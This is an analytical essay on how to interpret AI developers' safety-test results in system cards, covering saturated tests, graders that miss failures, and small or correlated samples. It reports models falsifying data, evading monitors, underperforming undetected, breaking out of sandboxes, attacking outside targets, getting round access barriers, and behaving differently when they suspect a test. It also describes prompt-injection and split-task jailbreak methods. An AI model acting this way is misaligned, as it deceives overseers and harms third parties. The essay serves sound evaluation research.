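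Developers can also have good reasons to leave out a benchmark. Astra's table includes neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had explained the problems with SWE-bench Verified more than six months before the launch, so leaving out Verified is easier to accept than an omission that a developer explains only after a bad result.

Outsiders can fill many of these gaps by testing a released model themselves, but they can't run a developer's internal benchmarks, which make up several rows of OpenAI's table. For those, a developer could publish a list of planned tests before it knows the results, as drug companies do when they register trials. Readers could then learn something from a missing result. Reuel and colleagues' records had a field for a link to such a plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

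## Near-perfect pass rates in AI developers' own safety tests

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's results on safety tests. The tests check, for example, whether the model refuses to help with a crime or ignores malicious instructions hidden in a web page (an attack called prompt injection). The newest models pass some of these tests almost every time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 99.99 percent against one group of attacks, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 99.90 percent for single harmful requests about child safety.

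The table lists some of the highest scores for the two models, which came out in the same week of September 2026.

| Test | Who wrote the prompts | Size or scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra: users trying to override the developer's instructions | GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | Direct attacks | 99.99% resisted |
| Astra: malicious instructions in outside content | GPT-Red | Indirect attacks | 99.79% resisted |
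| Astra: accepting that a monitor has blocked a command | OpenAI, after Astra's training | Office tasks | 100% complied |
| Astra: earlier coding tasks, run again | OpenAI staff, in their real work | 54,218 tasks | 99.94% without a serious flag |
| Fable 5.1: single harmful requests, claude.ai | Anthropic | 16 policy areas, 7 languages | 99.53% harmless |
| Fable 5.1: single child-safety requests, API | Anthropic | All tested languages | 99.90% harmless |
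| Fable 5.1: child-safety conversations, claude.ai | Claude Opus 4.6, following experts' instructions | Several turns each | 100% appropriate |

Anthropic adds safety instructions to every conversation on its own website, Claude.ai. It tested the model without such instructions on the API, which other companies use to build products on the model. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67 percent of the single harmful requests on the API and 99.53 percent on the website, so it failed about 11 times as often on the API. The website's score is therefore of little use to people who use the model through another company's product, unless that company has written good instructions of its own.

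### Replacing tests that every model passes

A test that every new model passes can no longer show which model is safer. OpenAI retired two older prompt-injection tests for this reason and now uses attacks generated by GPT-Red. On the indirect attacks, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 96.23 percent and Astra scored 99.79 percent. OpenAI says the direct attacks are already saturated.

Harder tests give lower scores. In one, Astra meets a barrier such as an "access denied" message during an office task and should not look for a way around it. Astra looked for one 19 percent of the time, and Sol 64 percent. On a set of attempts to extract forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol 59 percent, according to OpenAI. Fable 5.1's score on child safety falls from 99.90 percent for single requests to 84 percent for whole conversations on the API, where a simulated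 user gradually steers the model toward harm. (The margin of error on the 84 is 6 points.)

Anthropic has also made its tests harder. By February 2026, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 included new, more difficult tests. Anthropic reported a 98.76 percent harmless rate for Claude Opus 4.1 on requests in English only. Fable 5.1's 94.67 percent covers seven languages, so the lower rate doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is less safe than Opus 4.1. But Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34 percent on the current test, so Fable 5.1 did worse than its recent predecessor.

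The way companies build harder tests can make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI built one test set from conversations its existing models handled badly, and another from attacks an AI attacker had designed to defeat its earlier models. The earlier models were bound to do poorly on these, as OpenAI acknowledges. Humanity's Last Exam has the same flaw. A fairer comparison would use new prompts chosen without regard to how either model responded.

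### Four explanations for 99.79 percent

Astra's score of 99.79 percent on indirect prompt injection can be compared with a similar test by an outside company, Gray Swan. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts at the same scenario would succeed. The estimate was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for Sol. Because the attacks came from outside OpenAI, the improvement is good evidence that part of Astra's score reflects real resistance to such attacks.

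Case selection probably explains another part. OpenAI trained Astra to resist an automated attacker, using the same GPT-Red approach that supplied the test, so the score may measure how well Astra resists attacks like those it trained on. If each attempt succeeded independently 0.21 percent of the time, as OpenAI's score implies, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3 percent of the time, compared with the 8.5 percent Gray Swan found. The comparison is rough, because Gray Swan had picked its attacks and some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. But Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards turned on, which should have helped Astra.

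Result selection is harder to assess. OpenAI decided which tests to publish and could have left out a bad one, but it published several unwelcome findings, including that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic misbehaviour from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests to carry out tasks less often than any other model in the comparison. These disclosures show that neither company published only its successes, but outsiders cannot tell whether either left out other bad results.

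Judging bias would mean that the attack sometimes worked but the scoring missed it. This is less likely when success is a concrete event, such as a file leaving the computer, than when a grader has to decide whether a paragraph of advice is harmful.

### How many failures a clean run leaves room for

By the rule of three, a model that passes 1,000 independent prompts without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3 percent. Popular chatbots answer millions of requests, and a 0.3 percent failure rate would produce 30,000 failures in ten million requests like those in the test.

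A test of Astra by the research organisation Apollo Research shows how much the number of trials matters. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent). OpenAI reports Sol's result for 100 runs, in which Sol falsified data 36 times. If Apollo had stopped Astra's test after 100 runs, it would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsifications.

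Near-duplicate prompts give less information than their number suggests. Anthropic's new test of influence operations, such as running networks of fake citizens online, has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations generated from each, or 160 in all. Two conversations from one scenario share a goal and a set of tactics, so a model that handles the first correctly will probably handle the second correctly too. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

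effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of conversations per scenario and r is the correlation between their outcomes. If r is 0, all 160 count, and a clean run would put the failure rate below about 1.9 percent. If r is 0.5, the 160 conversations are worth about 29, and the limit rises to about 10 percent. If conversations from the same scenario always have the same outcome, only 16 count, and the limit is 17 percent.

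A margin of error can suggest how much independent evidence a score is based on. If Anthropic's margins are ordinary 95 percent intervals, the 0.08-point margin for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai corresponds to about 28,000 independent responses, and the 0.73-point margin on the API corresponds to only about 3,600. Anthropic may have collected fewer responses on the API or calculated that margin differently. Either way, the API score is less precise than the other models' scores beside it, which have margins of about 0.2 points.

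Even a large, varied test may not resemble what users ask. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. If a model fails half a percent of a test with 16 equally large subject areas, and all the failures are in one area, its failure rate in that area is 8 percent. In an app where half of the harmful requests concern that area, the failure rate on harmful requests would be 4 percent, eight times the published figure.

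The difference can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI warns that it designed many of its tests to be difficult, so their error rates do not represent ordinary use. The coding tasks in the table come closer to real use because they were real requests from OpenAI's employees. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the last request and had Astra respond again. None of the 54,218 responses received the most serious flag, which is for actions that belong to a broader harmful plan. If the tasks were independent, the rate of such flags would be below about 1 in 18,000. But employees of an AI company don't work like the general public, and OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about its internal use.

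### Graders that miss failures

People can't read tens of thousands of answers for every new model, so software does much of the grading. OpenAI has used an automatic grader for its standard tests of forbidden content and an AI monitor to check the coding tasks.

When pass rates are near perfect, a grader can miss a large share of failures and barely change the score. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful. A grader that misses half of them reports a pass rate of 99.95 percent instead of 99.90, and anyone who used that score to predict harm would expect half as much as actually occurs. A grader that catches all 10 but wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would add about ten false failures and double the apparent harm.

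Anthropic prefers the second kind of error. It grades harmful requests conservatively, and many of the drug-related answers it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for a later model, Fable 5.2, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the model is often right and the grading rubric wrong. No one can rule out either possibility from the pass rate without rereading a sample of the answers, including some that passed.

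Developers can check a grader directly by giving it answers that experts agree are harmful. If it catches 100 out of 100, it probably misses fewer than 3 percent of failures of that type. The test answers have to resemble the failures the new model would produce, since a grader that recognises a bomb recipe may still miss one split across five innocent-looking messages.

OpenAI ran a demanding version of this check on its monitors. It told Astra to misbehave and avoid detection, so the researchers knew the behaviour was bad. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks, and it also deliberately underperformed in tests without being detected. The monitors can therefore give a clean report when something is wrong, though these results don't show that Astra sabotages tasks or underperforms on its own initiative.

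This could matter in the coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious and 73 of Sol's, which OpenAI takes as a sign that Astra behaves better. But Astra is also less likely than Sol to mention misbehaviour in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitor reads. If the monitor caught 90 percent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42 percent of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. A gap that large seems unlikely, because the monitor also has access to the models' actions, and OpenAI found that highly destructive actions are usually obvious without the reasoning. A smaller gap could still account for part of the improvement.

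Known-bad cases can also show whether a test is able to fail a model. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test with a similar temptation. The model gets a very hard hacking problem, and the answer can be found on an easier target outside the permitted area. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4 percent of the time and Astra never did, so the test does not pass every model.

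On single requests about child safety, three of the four other Claude models in Anthropic's comparison scored 100 percent on the API, and the fourth scored 99.95 percent. These scores alone do little to show that the test can detect an unsafe model. Anthropic could check this by testing the same prompts on the "helpful-only" versions of its models, which it already makes without safeguards.

### Models that notice they are in a test

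If an AI model behaves better when it identifies a situation as a test in its reasoning, safety tests will understate how often it fails in ordinary use, even if every response is graded correctly.

Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning referred to being in a test in 41.1 percent of samples at its second-highest effort setting, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 percent at its highest setting. Apollo had three days to test Astra. It concluded that with so little time and so much evaluation awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

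If Astra always wrote down when it recognised a test, the share of runs where it did so would limit how much this awareness could have lowered its falsification rate. Suppose it recognised the data-falsification task as a test in half of its 10,000 runs and never cheated in those. All 17 falsifications would then come from the other 5,000 runs, a rate of 0.34 percent instead of 0.17, which is still a hundredth of Sol's. This limit doesn't hold if Astra can recognise a test without writing it down, which is a real concern because its reasoning has become less revealing.

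More realistic tests help. In the repeated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent for the models that originally did the work. When OpenAI dropped every task in which Astra or Sol had shown this awareness, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the original 53 percent. This is good evidence that openly expressed awareness did not produce the improvement.

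OpenAI also asked an AI judge to tell each simulated continuation from the real one. The judge mistook Astra's simulated continuation for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two newer versions of its model on November 9. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both suggested more often than any other recent Claude model that they might be in a test. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

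In the same round of testing, Anthropic put its models in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the more than 1,800 tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used something from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the tasks, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. Test awareness alone could explain the drop from 21 to 3.1 percent only if Mythos 5.2 recognised about 85 percent of the scenarios as tests, behaved perfectly in those, and behaved exactly like Mythos 5.1 in the rest. Opus 5.5 scored 3.3 percent while expressing less suspicion that it was being tested, so better training is the more likely explanation for most of the drop.

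Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that Astra attacked outside targets in some simulated security exercises, and that it often considered in its reasoning that the targets might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nobody can be hurt, the exercises overstate the danger. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. It noted that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting.

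### When a low score is the reassuring one

Developers also test whether a model could help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. A low score on these tests is reassuring, so any testing mistake that lowers the score makes the model look safer. A developer can unintentionally get a reassuring result by giving the model too little time, poor tools or a badly chosen format.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how much developers disclose about these tests. The researchers used STREAM, a checklist of details to report, such as the number of questions, the grading method and the scores of human experts. They applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed of the time. Usually, two of the three researchers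 assessed each test independently, and the companies could object before the assessment was final.

Eight of the 23 criteria were met in full by at least one of the three reports, eight more were met only in part, and seven were not met at all. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the developer had tried to get the best performance from the model, or a concrete result that would have proved its conclusion wrong. Disclosure also varied from test to test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while the Gemini report met no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

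The researchers give the example of a virology test in which models must find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent. The test's makers later ran the version they recommend, in which a model must pick out all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35. Scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling, which would have hidden a real increase in a dangerous skill. OpenAI disclosed which format it had used, but readers needed to know about the other one to see why that mattered.

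Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed a lot, and the three reports are now old. STREAM also measures only what a report includes, so a company could meet every criterion and still have run a weak test, though readers would then be able to see its weaknesses.

### What outsiders found in the same models

AISI's exercises are the closest outside comparison for the hacking test in which Astra never attacked the forbidden target. AISI gave Astra hard security problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), Astra attacked outside suppliers of open-source software, for example by trying to slip malicious code into their projects. When the instructions ruled out internet use more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

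OpenAI's zero and AISI's 12 percent can both be right. OpenAI planted two targets on the test's own systems, while AISI simulated a whole internet of possible targets. AISI also used other AI models to simulate the results of every action, which may have made the setting less convincing. OpenAI itself says that seeing no attacks on two planted services is limited evidence about anything else. AISI's result supports that caution, because a model with a perfect score on OpenAI's test failed a similar one about one time in eight.

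Even when outsiders test a model, its developer may decide what counts as a failure. The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help with hacking and reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that its policy allowed what the model had done in each. In 10 of the 11, the testers had split the work into pieces that looked harmless on their own. Four of those 10 ended in a working attack, but only after a second, weaker AI model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic's reading is reasonable, and the company published enough detail for others to disagree. Someone more worried about attackers who combine several models might count those four as failures.

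From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the evaluator METR examined Anthropic more closely than outsiders usually can, using internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold for this speedup at roughly double the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

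Later estimates differed partly because they covered different models. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given the acceleration as 1.7 times. METR's estimate was about 1.9 because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A reader who knew only about the released models would have underestimated how fast the company was moving.

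The card for Mythos 5.2 then gave an estimate of 1.88, with a range from 1.62 to 2.28, and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. Mowshowitz objects that 32 of the 100 recalculations behind this estimate came out at 2 or more. He also reports that the day after the model's release, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. An estimate just below the threshold is weak evidence that the true value is below it, and Anthropic both set the threshold and judged whether it had been crossed.

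### What an outsider would need to count

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They can test a model throughout its training, while Apollo had three days with Astra and never saw Sol's reasoning. Their specialists know the usage policies that the tests are meant to check. Security is another reason. OpenAI encrypts its copies of Astra and restricts access to them because a version without safeguards can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. A developer that published its questions about biological weapons might help somebody build such a weapon, or allow future models to train on the answers.

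The same concerns limit what an outsider can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

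In September 2026 Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. McCandlish described METR's review as separate from that commitment. Embedded evaluators could learn far more about the full set of tests than testers who receive a finished model for a few days. They could see which tests the company planned, how many versions of the model it tested and which tests it dropped. They could also reread answers that the graders had passed. How much the public learns depends on the evaluators' terms. If they may look only at tests that the company intends to publish, or may not report how many others there were, the public will learn little about how the published results were selected.

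Before testing starts, an AI developer could give embedded evaluators a list of its planned tests and the results that would count as failures, much as drug companies register their trials in advance. It could then let the evaluators publish how many of the listed tests appear in the system card. That count wouldn't reveal a dangerous question or show a rival how to train a better model, so security and commercial secrecy aren't strong reasons to withhold it.
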